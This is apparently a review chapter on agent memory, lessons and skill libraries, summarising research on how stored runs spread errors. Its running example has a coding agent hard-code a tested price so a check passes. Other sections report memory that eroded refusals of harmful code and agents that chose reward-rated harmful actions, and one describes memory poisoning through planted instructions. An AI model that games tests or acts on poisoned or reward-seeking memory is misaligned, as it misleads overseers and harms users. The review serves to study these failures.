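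According to OpenAI's *Memories*, Codex builds memory files in the background from earlier conversations. The feature is off by default. Codex waits until a conversation has been idle for a while, skips short ones, and removes secrets from the memories it generates. One model extracts memories from each conversation and another consolidates them. The stored files include supporting evidence from the conversations. OpenAI advises teams to use ordinary project documentation for rules that must always apply.

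Both companies have found that stores like these get worse over time. Anthropic's *Dreams* describes memory stores that fill up with duplicates, contradictions and stale entries over many sessions. In its remedy, still a research preview, a model reads a store and up to 100 past transcripts, then writes a new, reorganised store. The old store stays unchanged, so a developer can compare the two and discard the new one. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes a similar background process for ChatGPT, which changes a note about an upcoming trip into the past tense once the trip is over.

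These products mainly keep notes that a model has condensed from past sessions. Xiong and colleagues instead stored each task with its full solution, which makes it easier to measure whether the agent copies them.

### Four rules for adding records

Xiong and colleagues tested three agents. EHRAgent writes code to answer clinicians' questions from electronic health records, and it retrieved four records from its memory for each of 2,392 questions. AgentDriver predicts the path a car should take over the next three seconds, and it retrieved one record for each of 2,000 cases. The CIC-IoT Agent classifies the traffic of internet-connected devices as one of 34 types, mostly attacks, and it retrieved three records for each of 1,200 cases. Most of the runs used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024.

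Each agent began with 100 to 180 records and then followed one of four rules:

- Fixed memory: the agent adds nothing.
- Add everything: the agent stores every run.
- Model filter: the agent stores a run if a language model judges it good.
- Strict filter: the agent stores a run if it matches the known correct answer. This rule stands in for a careful human reviewer.

The table gives the share of tasks each agent got right, with the final number of records in brackets.

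| Rule | EHRAgent | AgentDriver | CIC-IoT Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed memory | 16.9% (100) | 40.5% (180) | 60.3% (100) |
| Add everything | 13.0% (2,411) | 32.5% (2,125) | 60.0% (1,300) |
| Model filter | 31.4% (1,881) | 37.0% (1,161) | 60.7% (1,083) |
| Strict filter | 38.9% (1,012) | 50.9% (1,178) | 63.3% (860) |

EHRAgent and AgentDriver performed worse when they stored everything than when they stored nothing new. On the traffic task, the two rules differed by only three cases out of 1,200. The strict filter performed best on every task, and the success rate of agents that used it kept rising over the run, while that of agents that stored everything stagnated or declined.

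The model filter nearly doubled EHRAgent's accuracy but left AgentDriver below the fixed memory. For EHRAgent, the filter was only the agent's own signal that it had finished the task. The agent added 1,781 records but answered only about 750 questions correctly, so at least 1,030 of the added records, or 58%, must have been wrong. Surprisingly, this store still beat 100 curated examples. A record with a wrong final answer may still contain useful code, such as a correct way to look up a patient, but the experiment did not test this.

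### Experience-following and error propagation

To explain these results, Xiong and colleagues measured how much each new solution resembled the retrieved one. For EHRAgent they used a code plagiarism detector. Solutions were more alike when the new task was closer to the retrieved task, a pattern they call experience-following. It also appeared when they ran AgentDriver on GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.

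This correlation doesn't prove that the agent copies, since similar tasks often have similar correct answers. A further test on AgentDriver is more convincing. The researchers kept the same retrieved examples but replaced the agent's stored solutions with the correct ones, so any difference in performance comes from errors in the stored solutions. A gap appeared at once, and it widened over time for the add-everything rule and the model filter. With the strict filter the gap closed, and after about 2,000 tasks the agent did slightly better with its own stored solutions than with the correct ones. In another test, the researchers added random noise to the initial solutions and didn't let the agent add new ones. Performance dropped within 500 tasks.

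Xiong and colleagues call this widening gap error propagation. A bad record leads to a bad run, the system stores that run, and a later task retrieves it. The effect of a small verifier error rate can grow this way because each accepted error gives later runs a worse example.

*When Errors Become Memories* (2026) tracked single errors injected into two 7-billion-parameter models that keep updating a memory during a conversation. One turn later the error was in the memory, and targeted questions usually revealed it. Its influence faded over later turns, but it could remain in the memory after disappearing from the model's ordinary answers.

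A related problem occurs when a model condenses past runs into lessons and an error in those runs becomes part of a new lesson. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) calls this error reproduction. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) finds that such degradation also occurs with newer models.

### Misaligned replay and deletion

Some records keep matching new tasks without helping, which Xiong and colleagues call misaligned experience replay. The new task resembles the stored one, but the agent's solution ends up unlike the stored solution, so the agent has to rely on its own reasoning. Xiong and colleagues targeted these records by deleting the ones that had performed badly.

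They tested three deletion rules. The periodic rule removes records that tasks have rarely retrieved in a recent period. For EHRAgent, a record had to go if none of the last 200 tasks had retrieved it. The history-based rule looks at what happened after retrieval. If $m$ later tasks have used a record, and $\Phi(q_j, e_j)$ scores the agent's solution to the $j$-th of them, the system deletes the record when

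$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \Phi(q_j, e_j) \le \beta$$

provided that $m$ is large enough for the average to mean something. For EHRAgent the minimum was about five retrievals, and $\beta$ was 0.7 with the strict filter. A record that had helped with ten tasks, six of them successful, would have an average of 0.6 and be gone. The third rule combines the other two. The paper's formula for it would delete a record only when both rules agree, but the resulting stores were smaller than under either rule alone, so the experiments presumably deleted a record when either rule applied.

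With the strict filter deciding both what to add and what to delete, the results were as follows.

| Deletion rule | EHRAgent | AgentDriver | CIC-IoT Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.9% (1,012) | 50.9% (1,178) | 63.3% (860) |
| Periodic | 39.0% (302) | 50.9% (467) | 61.8% (148) |
| History-based | 42.7% (784) | 51.8% (846) | 67.7% (755) |
| Combined | 42.9% (248) | 49.8% (323) | 63.5% (82) |

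The periodic rule removed at least 60% of the records with almost no loss in performance, so most stored runs contributed little. The history-based rule improved accuracy on all three tasks. In EHRAgent, the records it removed had matched new tasks about as well as the records it kept, but the agent's solutions had resembled the removed records much less. These records may have misled the agent, or only taken places in the prompt that better examples could have filled.

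When a model supplied the scores, the same rule lowered AgentDriver's performance from 37.0% to 34.0% and the CIC-IoT Agent's from 60.7% to 53.1%, while EHRAgent gained less than a point. Under this rule, a verifier that misjudges runs not only stores bad records but also later deletes good ones.

Xiong and colleagues also tested harder conditions. They sorted the tasks into three groups and presented one group after another, so that the kind of task changed abruptly. Performance generally stayed close to that on the unsorted tasks. A memory capped at 100 records, which deleted some to make room for new ones, still beat a fixed memory of the same size.

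### Newer models and other tasks

GPT-4o-mini is far weaker than the models of late 2026, and GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 also date from 2024. Several 2026 studies test for the same effects with newer models or different agents, but none repeats the original experiment.

*MemDev-Bench* (2026) tests five memory systems for coding agents on the histories of real repositories. The researchers took 76 tasks that the agent had solved in all three attempts without memory, and read the runs in which it failed with memory. In 115 of those runs, memory had visibly shaped the decision or edit that went wrong. The agents tended to follow a retrieved record as the solution without reconsidering it for the current task. Most often they applied an old fix to the wrong component or at the wrong stage, and less often they kept to a remembered edit despite contradictory new evidence.

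Stronger models may have less to gain from useful memories. *REM* (2026) gave the same memory to five models that could resolve between 20% and 53% of a set of coding tasks without help. The three weaker models gained 4.0, 4.1 and 1.0 percentage points from a document of past experience. The two strongest lost between 2.0 and 9.1 points under every memory condition, and Claude Opus 4.8 fell from 47.5% to 39.4%. The pattern persisted when the researchers supplied an ideal document, so better retrieval would not have fixed it. They suggest that the document displaced reasoning that would have led the strong models to the bug on their own. Each model had only one run in this comparison, so the individual figures are uncertain.

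Robots can copy positions from memory almost exactly. In *Review the Episodes, Refine the Lessons* (2026), a robot failed in 93 of 510 test episodes. In 41 of these failures, at least a quarter of the points it moved to were within a centimetre of coordinates in its memory. But copying alone did not predict failure. On a nut-tightening task, the robot used stored positions for more than half of its movements in all six failures and all 14 successes.

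Irrelevant records can do harm even when the tasks have little in common. In the warehouse tasks of *MemTransfer* (2026), extra relevant examples helped an agent with episodic memory, but replacing them with histories of other tasks lowered its success. A record can also do harm because it resembles the current task. *STRATA* (2026) describes an agent in a simulated science laboratory that had to find a living thing. Its memory returned a procedure for a similar-looking task with the opposite goal. Xiong and colleagues' misaligned records failed to guide their agent, but this agent followed the retrieved procedure word for word. It scored −100 with one model and −80 with another, on a task that an agent without memory solved.

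A filter between retrieval and the prompt can reduce the interference. *PATH-Bench* (2026) has a model judge each retrieved record against the current task, then gives the agent the full record, only its general pattern, or nothing. This reduced forgetting in every condition across three agents and two datasets, by up to 16.8 percentage points on coding problems but at most 3.8 on tool-use tasks. The filter judges whether a record fits the task, so it may not catch a fitting record that contains a bad solution.

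### Accumulated memory and safety

An agent's memory can also change which actions it will take. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) introduced the term misevolution for self-evolution that leads to unintended and harmful behaviour, and tested for it in memory, weights, tools and workflows.

One memory experiment tested SE-Agent, a coding agent that distils strategies from its past runs, with Qwen3-Coder-480B as its model. The agent first collected strategies over three rounds of work on a standard set of real software bugs. The researchers then asked it to write harmful code, with and without those strategies in its context. With the strategies, the refusal rate fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, and the attack success rate rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. The other 25% of requests ended in neither a refusal nor a successful attack.

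The strategies in this memory came from ordinary bug fixing, and nobody had planted them. Shao and colleagues suspect that the agent relied on past experience without reflecting on it. They compared the strategies only with an empty memory, so the results don't show how much of the drop came from the strategies' content. Any long text about solving coding tasks might have made the agent less likely to refuse.

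In another experiment, the researchers wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each case had a history of actions and their ratings, followed by a new request for which the best-rated action would be wrong. They inserted the histories using the prompt format of AgentNet, an agent system that stores successful and failed runs. In one medical case, reassurance and advice to breathe deeply had earned good ratings, and an agent running on Gemini-2.5-Pro gave the same advice to a user with a gunshot wound.

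The study covered seven leading models from 2025. Top models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, chose what had scored well over the interests of the user or the business in more than 60% of cases. GPT-5 did so least often and Gemini-2.5-Pro most often. None of the models did so without the records. The researchers wrote the histories themselves, so the 60% figure measures how models respond to misleading records, not how often such records arise in practice.

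In one simulation, a customer-service agent based on Qwen2.5-72B accumulated its own records while serving simulated users for 100 rounds, and the researchers tested it on ten requests every ten rounds. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, then worsened sharply. Between rounds 50 and 60, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, after which it associated refunds with good ratings. In contrast, the safety of models that trained on their own data declined gradually. The simulation shows that one record can trigger an abrupt change, but with a single incident and only ten requests per test, it provides little evidence of how common this is.

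Telling the agent that its memories were only for reference and that it had to decide independently helped somewhat. SE-Agent's refusal rate recovered to 66.9%, and the attack success rate fell to 13.1%. In the feedback cases, the average rate of unsafe choices dropped from 71.8% to 51.4%. Neither returned to its level without memory.

### Planted records

Anyone who can influence what an agent sees may also be able to influence what it remembers. If an agent has no persistent memory, a malicious instruction on a web page loses its effect when the session ends. If the agent saves the instruction to memory, the instruction can affect later sessions in which the attacker has no part.

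Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems*, measured how well such material survives in Hermes, an open-source agent framework that updates itself. All 40 of the attacks they tried, on confidentiality, integrity, availability and privacy, persisted. The framework's security scanner blocked only one in 40 on the agent's self-update route. The two figures presumably come from different measurements, since a blocked attack could hardly have persisted. The attacks covered self-updates in general, so the figures do not apply to episodic memory alone.

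OpenAI's Codex lets users stop conversations that involved web searches or other external tools from generating memories. This setting can keep planted records out of memory, but it also stops the agent from learning from legitimate research in those conversations. Without it, planted records and honest mistakes are hard to tell apart by similarity, because either can be retrieved if it resembles the next task.

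### How the shipping-cost run spreads

The coding agent's episodic memory now holds a record whose task reads "repair the function that computes shipping cost" and whose solution ends with the hard-coded 14.50. A week later, a customer complains about the price of a 5 kg parcel to zone 4, and a new test expects 22.80. The new task's description is almost the same as the old one, so the old record ranks first in retrieval.

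The number 14.50 is useless here, but the agent can still copy the pattern of several failed attempts at the formula, then one line with the expected price, then a passing test. If it does, it will add a line that returns 22.80 and pass as well. Its own run becomes a second record, and a task about tax or discounts might retrieve both. If the agent retrieves four records at a time, as EHRAgent did, four such runs are enough to fill the prompt with hard-coded answers.

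None of the filters that Xiong and colleagues tested would be certain to keep this run out of memory. The add-everything rule would store it. A model filter might flag the suspicious line, or might consider only the passing test. Even their strict filter compares an output with a known answer, and the function does return 14.50. The verifier would have to test the function on other parcels to catch the shortcut.

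Deletion may even favour the shortcut. Every run that copies it passes its test, so the record's average score is 1 and the history-based rule keeps it. Agents retrieve the record often, so the periodic rule keeps it too. A genuine repair in the same store might lead later agents to rewrite formulas, which sometimes fails, so the history-based rule could remove it.

The agent can also learn poor checking from the old run. *Memory Transfer Learning* (2026) examined tasks that coding agents solved without memory but failed with it. One of the main causes was what the paper calls false validation confidence, in which remembered checks led agents to rely on superficial tests and miss parts of the specification. The shipping record contains a check of this kind, which tests only one parcel with one price.

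Claude Code might save nothing from the run, because the model is supposed to skip debugging fixes. But if a user saw the test pass and praised the approach, the model could still write a note recommending it. In a store of full runs, deleting the original record leaves the copies that later tasks made, each with its own passing test.

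## Keeping raw records or keeping lessons drawn from them

The hard-coded price spread through episodic memory because the agent stored whole runs, code included. Many systems instead have a model read the finished run and write a lesson, which is a short rule, summary or strategy that later tasks can use without the run. From the shipping-cost run it might write, "If changes to a formula keep failing the test, handle the tested case separately." This lesson applies to tax and discounts just as easily as to shipping, but it leaves out the fact that the test covered a single parcel. Without that fact, a reader can't see that the advice is bad.

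### How a model turns runs into lessons

*More Memory, Worse Agents* writes the step of drawing lessons from records as $s = \phi(H)$, where $H$ is a set of stored runs, $\phi$ is a call to a language model with a fixed prompt, and $s$ is the text it returns. Methods differ mainly in which runs they put in $H$ and what they do with $s$ afterwards.

ExpeL, an early method from 2024, compared failed runs with successful ones to derive rules that hold across tasks. *Self-Consolidation for Self-Evolving Agents* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar system, EvoSC. EvoSC gives the model one successful dialogue and one failed one, and has it identify the probable cause of the error. For questions about a database of linked facts, one lesson was the order in which to call the available functions. EvoSC keeps its lessons in a queue, where new ones replace the oldest.

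ReasoningBank extracts lessons after every task, whether the agent succeeded or failed, and relies on the agent to judge its own success. Each lesson has a title, a short description and a paragraph of content, and the agent retrieves the relevant ones for each new task. Agentic Context Engineering (ACE) instead updates its playbook in small increments.

### What compression gains and what it drops

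The shorter length matters because raw runs quickly fill a context window. When Yu and colleagues gave a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model 32 past runs, the text did not fit in the window.

Tam, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness*, measured how compressing the record of past attempts affects agents that try one machine-learning problem 50 or 100 times and get a score after each attempt. With a limit of 32,000 tokens, the baseline agent saw its 6.2 most recent attempts on average. A second version, called folding, summarized each attempt in two to four sentences and let the agent reopen any attempt in full. This version showed the agent 42 attempts in about a third fewer tokens. Folding beat the baseline for all three models on both benchmarks, by 8.6% on average.

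A third version merged the older attempts into one running summary. It used about as many tokens as folding but gained only 0.3%. Evidently, shortening the text was not enough, and the agent also needed a way to retrieve individual attempts.

A lesson drawn from a record is most damaging when it leaves out the condition under which it held. *Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a simulated shop where the agent has to leave the results page before it can search again. The agent forgot to do this, got an error, and correctly worked out why. But it stored the lesson that it should always go back from a results page, which would keep it from ever opening a product.

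Tam and colleagues found similar losses when a model combined existing lessons. Two lessons about matrix multiplication required 32-bit precision and included a warning that the suggested approach was untested. The merged version had an unfilled placeholder where the precision should have been, and no warning. In another run, the system added a rule about tuning decision trees to every later prompt. The rule stayed there even after the agent switched to a neural network, which produced all 14 of the later record scores.

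Zhao and colleagues hired three people to check lessons that agents had drawn from failed runs. The table gives the range over eleven combinations of model, method and benchmark. One lesson can have several faults.

| Fault in the lesson | Share of lessons checked |
|---|---|
| It credits a step that contributed to the failure | 20–44% |
| It blames the wrong cause, or one without evidence | 25–53% |
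| It drops a condition or overstates its certainty | 20–35% |
| It gives an instruction likely to cause further failures | 23–43% |

A stronger model helped somewhat. With the same method, GPT-5.6 Sol had lower rates than Qwen3.5-27B in ten of twelve comparisons, though its rates were still between 20% and 39%.

### Ten rounds with four kinds of memory

*More Memory, Worse Agents* is the most direct comparison of raw records with lessons. The researchers ran three open models on ALFWorld (household tasks described in text), WebShop (online shopping) and ScienceWorld (elementary science experiments). In each of ten rounds, an agent attempted 50 training tasks and updated its memory as it went. The researchers then froze the memory and tested the agent on held-out tasks, with 134 for ALFWorld, 100 for WebShop and 60 for ScienceWorld. They ran every experiment with three random seeds.

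One agent stored raw runs, another stored lessons, and a third stored both. The fourth used the paper's method, Anti-Persistence, which stores only runs and outcomes. When a task arrives, this agent retrieves similar runs, may have a model write a lesson from them for that task, and throws away any such lesson afterwards.

The table shows average success on held-out tasks after the tenth round, with each benchmark counting equally.

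| Memory | Llama-4-Scout | Qwen3-Coder-Next | Gemma-4-31B | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.0% | 44.5% | 53.4% | 40.6% |
| Raw runs | 35.6% | 59.6% | 65.2% | 53.5% |
| Stored lessons | 33.0% | 52.3% | 61.6% | 49.0% |
| Both | 25.3% | 55.1% | 67.6% | 49.3% |
| Lessons made for the task, then discarded | 43.9% | 67.5% | 68.2% | 59.9% |

For every model, stored lessons were better than no memory. They were worse than raw runs, and adding them to raw runs lowered the average by about four points. The ExpeL baseline averaged 45.0%.

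Anti-Persistence also has a selector that the other agents lack. It can pass the retrieved runs on unchanged, or ask for action patterns from successes, a broader strategy from successes, or warnings from failures. To choose, it looks at up to ten similar past tasks and scores each option $\mu$ as

$$U(\mu) = \hat r_\mu + c\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{n_\mu}}$$

Here $\hat r_\mu$ is the option's average reward on those tasks, weighted towards closer and more recent ones, $N$ is the number of tasks, $n_\mu$ is how many of them used the option, and $c$ is 0.5. The second term favours options that the agent has rarely tried. In the paper's worked example, warnings from failures had an average reward of 0.65 over two of the ten tasks, which gave them the highest score, $0.65 + 0.54 = 1.19$.

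Part of the 59.9% may therefore come from the selector. A narrower test kept the selector and changed only what happened to the lesson after the task. Discarding the lesson gave higher success than storing it in all four settings. With Llama, success was 54.7% against 26.7% on ALFWorld and 46.3% against 34.0% on WebShop. With Qwen, it was 96.0% against 92.7% on ALFWorld and 54.0% against 47.3% on WebShop. This is the best evidence in the paper that storage itself does harm.

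### Error reproduction

The paper attributes this to a loop called error reproduction. A faulty lesson enters the prompt and shapes a run. The system stores the run, and a model later draws a new lesson from it with the same fault. Unlike in error propagation, the fault gets into a new lesson, even if the model writing it never sees the old one.

Zhao and colleagues recorded the first half of such a loop. After one failed support call, an agent stored the lesson that it should stop troubleshooting and transfer the customer if three explanations had not worked. On two later calls, it cited this lesson and transferred the customer before trying all the repairs. In one of them, the agent had caused the confusion by presenting internal function names as menu items. Both calls failed, but nobody reran them without the lesson to see whether they would have succeeded.

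Deleting the first lesson stops the agent from retrieving it again, but leaves in place the runs it shaped and any other lessons drawn from those runs. A developer can delete those too, but only with a record of which lessons were in the prompt during each run. The leftover runs do no harm unless the system retrieves them.

The paper describes one pass through the loop with three probabilities. Let $q$ be the chance that the runs given to the model include one made with a faulty lesson in the prompt, $\alpha$ the chance that the model then writes a faulty lesson, and $\eta$ the chance that the memory accepts it. The chance of all three is $q\alpha\eta$, or 18% with invented values of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9. Keeping runs made with faulty lessons out of the input makes $q$ zero, and storing no lessons makes $\eta$ zero.

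A zero $\eta$ would not solve the coding agent's problem. If a developer deletes the lesson about handling the tested case separately, the shipping-cost run is still in memory, marked as a success, and the next model asked for patterns from successful runs may well write the lesson again. Anti-Persistence could write the same lesson for every pricing task and discard it each time. Its one advantage is that the run still contains the line returning 14.50, which a careful reader could notice.

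The loop is plausible, but the direct evidence for it is weak. The researchers flagged a lesson if the agent's success rate was at least five percentage points lower on held-out tasks that retrieved it than on the other held-out tasks. In most of six settings, lessons descended from a flagged lesson were more likely to be flagged too, by as much as 55 points for Llama on ALFWorld. But a lesson can be flagged because it is retrieved for hard tasks, and the paper gives no group sizes. The experiments show that stored lessons lowered success much more clearly than they show why.

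### How far to trust the comparison

The researchers were testing their own method, and its lead over raw runs depends on its settings. On WebShop with Qwen, Anti-Persistence scored 54.0% and raw runs scored 50.7%. Eight variants of Anti-Persistence, each with one setting changed, such as how many runs the agent retrieves, scored between 44.7% and 50.0%, all below raw runs. On ALFWorld the same variants scored 86.0% to 92.0%, still above the 84.4% for raw runs. The ALFWorld lead therefore looks solid, but the WebShop lead could come from a lucky choice of defaults.

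Llama accounts for much of the harm shown in the table. With both kinds of memory, it averaged 1.15 model calls per ScienceWorld task, against 5.25 with raw runs alone, so it apparently quit almost at once. The paper does not establish the cause. For Gemma, the best of the three models, storing both kinds of memory beat storing raw runs alone, and Anti-Persistence led by only 0.6 points.

The experiments used only three seeds, and the standard deviation across them reached 6.3 points in one setting. Anti-Persistence still beat raw runs in all nine combinations of model and benchmark, by 6.4 points on average, which is unlikely to be due to chance alone. But the combinations share models and tasks, so the researchers treat their significance tests as exploratory.

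### SkillEvolBench and commercial models

*SkillEvolBench* (Lei, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which helps answer the objection that only small open models suffer. The benchmark has 180 tasks in 30 families, covering work such as debugging, data processing and scheduling. An agent first attempts three learning tasks from a family. After an attempt, a separate model call gets a condensed record of the run and the verifier's feedback, and can write or revise a skill, which is a set of written instructions with optional files. The researchers then freeze the skills and give the agent three harder tasks from the same family. One places the problem in a new context, one offers a shortcut that passes shallow checks, and one requires combining several skills.

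The control group retrieved the condensed records themselves. These are averages over the ten models:

| Memory | All harder tasks | Tasks with a tempting shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.7% | 43.7% |
| Condensed records of runs | 37.6% | 44.7% |
| Skills, revised after failures only | 32.1% | 38.3% |
| Skills, updated after every attempt | 35.1% | 41.0% |

The shortcut tasks are similar to the shipping-cost case, since the verifier also checks how the agent worked, looking for tricks such as hard-coded constants. On these tasks, the agents did worse with skills they had written themselves than with no memory.

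Skills often helped on the tasks that produced them. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 38.9% of the learning tasks without skills and 48.9% when it retried them with its finished skills. On the harder tasks, its success fell from 37.8% without skills to 32.2% with them. Making the model save extra scripts and reference files with each update did not help. When models wrote their own skills, this lowered average success on the harder tasks to 1.1 points below the average without skills.

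These differences are small. The best and worst memory methods were about 5 points apart, while the easiest and hardest kinds of work were 42 points apart. Each model attempted 90 harder tasks, so one task is worth 1.1 points. The "raw" records were also summaries, so the result favours a condensed account of one run over general instructions but does not show whether full transcripts would do even better.

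### Lessons from failures alone

Revising skills only after failures gave the lowest score in that table. Zhao and colleagues studied an extreme version, in which agents started with no experience and learned only from failed runs, without seeing the verifier's judgement. The researchers tested ReasoningBank and two other methods with ten models in four environments, and for each model they picked practice tasks that it had failed in all three attempts.

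After each update, the agent retried the task it had just learned from. It often recovered some of these tasks but rarely improved on held-out ones. On a copy of a Reddit-like forum, one Qwen model recovered 11.1% of its practice tasks, while its held-out success fell from 55.6% to 48.1%. The held-out test had only 27 tasks, so the drop was two tasks. The same pattern across many models is stronger evidence, and extending the practice to 800 household tasks did not change it.

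Faulty lessons explain only part of this. With only lessons that people had checked and found correct, the agents recovered slightly more practice tasks in all five combinations tested. In four of the five, however, their success on held-out tasks still ended no higher than without any lessons. Even the correct lessons were too closely tied to the steps of the tasks they came from.

Showing the agents the verifier's feedback helped a little, as did letting them return to the environment to investigate a failure. Learning from successful runs helped much more. Unlike a failed run, a successful one contains a complete sequence of steps that works. The comparison is not quite fair, though, because the successful runs came from tasks the model had already solved in all three attempts.

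### When stored lessons help

Storing lessons did improve results in the autoresearch study, where Tam and colleagues started each problem with an empty library and let a model add lessons after every attempt. Even without upkeep, the library improved results by 2.1% over having none. Removing lessons that the agent had not selected for five attempts in a row improved results by a further 4.1% and, on one benchmark, left 31 lessons at the end instead of 312. Merging similar lessons gained 2.2%, and turning proven ones into permanent rules gained 3.0%.

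This study stands apart because its agent works on the same problem throughout and gets a numerical score after each attempt. A lesson from attempt 12 therefore still concerns the program the agent is editing at attempt 40, and the scores can correct a bad lesson within a few attempts. Even in this setting, folding, which keeps every attempt accessible, gained about twice as much as the best way of managing lessons. When Tam and colleagues combined folding with pruning, their agent won medals in 16 of 22 machine-learning competitions, compared with 13 and 14 for two existing systems. They reset the library for each problem and did not test whether lessons carry over to other problems.

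Pruning worked less well in *More Memory, Worse Agents*. One baseline, AutoRefine, regularly deleted the lessons it scored as least useful and averaged 46.7%, compared with 49.0% for lessons without pruning. AutoRefine also wrote and retrieved lessons differently, so pruning may not explain the gap. But its usefulness score depends on whether tasks that retrieved a lesson succeeded, which penalises good lessons that come up on hard tasks. That problem is smaller when every attempt is at the same task.

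The quality of the lessons matters too. In a side experiment in the same paper, GPT-5.5 wrote matched pairs of skills, one with a correct rule and one with an incorrect rule. On 30 tasks involving everyday apps, Qwen succeeded 23% of the time without skills, 40% with the correct ones and 20% with the incorrect ones. In another experiment, GPT-5.5 screened each new lesson before the agent stored it, as skill libraries also do, and success on WebShop rose from 38.7% to 46.0%. But the screened lessons didn't help the Anti-Persistence agent, which already made its own lessons for each task. Its success fell from 56.0% to 44.0% when it received them.

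Yu and colleagues also report gains from EvoSC, which gives the agent both lessons and raw runs. On database tasks with one past run in the prompt, a small Llama model succeeded 71.2% of the time with EvoSC and 41.6% with the run alone. With 32 runs, the figures were 77.8% and 70.2%, so the benefit was largest when the agent had few past runs to use. EvoSC also trains a few prompt tokens to capture what longer histories contain, and the comparison doesn't separate their effect from that of the lessons.

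On this evidence, stored lessons are most likely to help when the agent keeps working on the same problem, when they come from runs that really succeeded, and when something checks them. The shipping-cost lesson could meet the first condition and appear to meet the other two, because its run was marked as a success and a model that screened the lesson without seeing the run might take it for sensible advice about special cases.

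## Skill libraries and reusable procedures

The shipping-cost lesson was a sentence of advice, and the agent still had to work out how to apply it. A skill stores the procedure itself, as code the agent can run or instructions it can follow. If the agent turns its shipping-cost run into a skill, it will start the next pricing task with a procedure for getting the test to pass.

*A Systematic Survey of Agentic Skills* (Badhe, Shah and colleagues, 2026) defines a skill by six parts: the condition that activates it, its instructions, the constraints under which it applies, the tools it uses, its control flow, and its intended effects. Under this definition, a web-search tool alone is not a skill, but it becomes part of one when someone adds steps for checking errors and falling back on a saved copy of a page. A standing instruction in every prompt doesn't count either, because agents load skills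 only when a task calls for them.

### Voyager's library of programs

*Voyager* (Wang, Xie et al., 2023) introduced an influential early skill library for an agent that plays Minecraft, a game in which players gather materials and craft better tools. Its skills are JavaScript programs, such as one that crafts a stone shovel. GPT-4 proposes a task suited to the agent's current abilities and writes a program for it, with instructions to keep the function generic so that later programs can reuse it. The software runs the program and returns any error messages and game feedback to GPT-4, for example that the agent is two planks short. A second GPT-4 instance uses the task and the agent's state to judge whether the program worked. If it did, the program enters the library. After four unsuccessful rounds, the agent tries a different task.

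GPT-3.5 writes a description of each program, and the software indexes the program by the description's embedding. When a new task arrives, GPT-3.5 drafts a general suggestion for solving it. The software searches with this suggestion and the latest game feedback, then puts the five closest programs in GPT-4's prompt. New programs can call old ones, so the agent builds complex skills from simpler ones.

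The library made little difference to the first tools. Over three runs, the agent reached stone tools after an average of 11 rounds of prompting with the library and 9 without it. Iron tools took 21 rounds with the library and 29 without. The benefit was clearer when Wang and colleagues emptied the agent's inventory, moved it to a new world and set four unfamiliar tasks. These took an average of 18 to 21 rounds each with the library and 26 to 36 without. Another agent, AutoGPT, failed all 12 attempts at these tasks on its own but succeeded in four of 12 with Voyager's library. Three runs per task are few, but AutoGPT's result suggests that the programs are useful to agents other than the one that wrote them.

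### The SKILL.md folder

Current agents such as Claude Code and Codex load skills from folders of text and code. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) introduced the format, and the company published it as an open standard that December. Agent Skills' *Specification* requires only one file, SKILL.md, which opens with a name of up to 64 characters and a description of up to 1,024 characters. The description should explain what the skill does and when to use it. The instructions follow in any form. Optional fields cover the licence, the required environment and the tools the agent may use without asking. The folder can also contain scripts, reference documents and templates.

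The agent loads this material in stages. At startup it sees only the name and description of each installed skill, about 100 tokens per skill. If a description seems to fit the task, the agent reads the whole SKILL.md file, which the specification recommends keeping under 5,000 tokens. It opens the other files only when it needs them, and it can run a script without loading the code into its context. Anthropic's example is a PDF skill with a script that extracts the fields of a form and works the same way every time.

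People write most of these skills. Anthropic advises developers to find tasks the agent struggles with and write skills to fill those gaps. It also suggests asking Claude to save its successful approaches and common mistakes as a skill. In 2025, it hoped that agents would eventually create, edit and evaluate skills on their own.

The SKILL.md format has no dedicated fields for a skill's origin, tests or success rate, though developers can add their own. *Learning by Doing* (Chalef, Evans and colleagues, 2026) describes a commercial service, Zep Agent Skills, that keeps this information in a fuller record and generates the SKILL.md file from it.

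| Part of the entry | Voyager | SKILL.md folder | Zep's record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procedure | A JavaScript program | Written instructions, with optional scripts | Ordered steps, decisions and expected observations |
| When to use it | A description, stored as an embedding | A description | Conditions for use and non-use, with preconditions |
| Dependencies | Calls to other programs | Optional notes on environment and tools | The tools and environments where it applies |
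| Evidence | None | No dedicated field | Links to events in the runs behind it |
| Record of use | None | No dedicated field | Verified successes and failures |

### What a skill is worth

A skill is worth the improvement it brings over the same agent without it, minus what it costs:

$$U(s) = v\,(p_s - p_0) - c_s$$

Here $p_s$ is the agent's success rate with the skill, $p_0$ is its success rate on the same tasks without it, $v$ is the value of one success, and $c_s$ is the extra cost per task. If a skill raises success from 60% to 70% on tasks worth $2 each, it adds 20 cents of value per task, so it is not worth having if it also adds 25 cents of model calls per task.

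Many systems track only $p_s$. In *Memento-Skills* (2026), a skill's utility is its number of successes divided by its number of uses. A skill with 90% success looks excellent by this measure, even if the agent would succeed 95% of the time without it. Estimating $p_0$ requires running the agent without the skill, which costs money and, in a deployed product, may give some users worse service.

Agents often succeed at about the same rate with skills they wrote themselves as without them. In *Evolve Where It Matters*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had three models write a skill for each of 207 tasks before attempting it. GPT-5.5 solved 90 tasks with its skills and 88 without, Claude Opus 4.8 solved 90 and 85, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved 71 and 73. The models wrote these skills from general knowledge, but in SkillEvolBench, skills that agents wrote after practice also barely helped on harder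 tasks.

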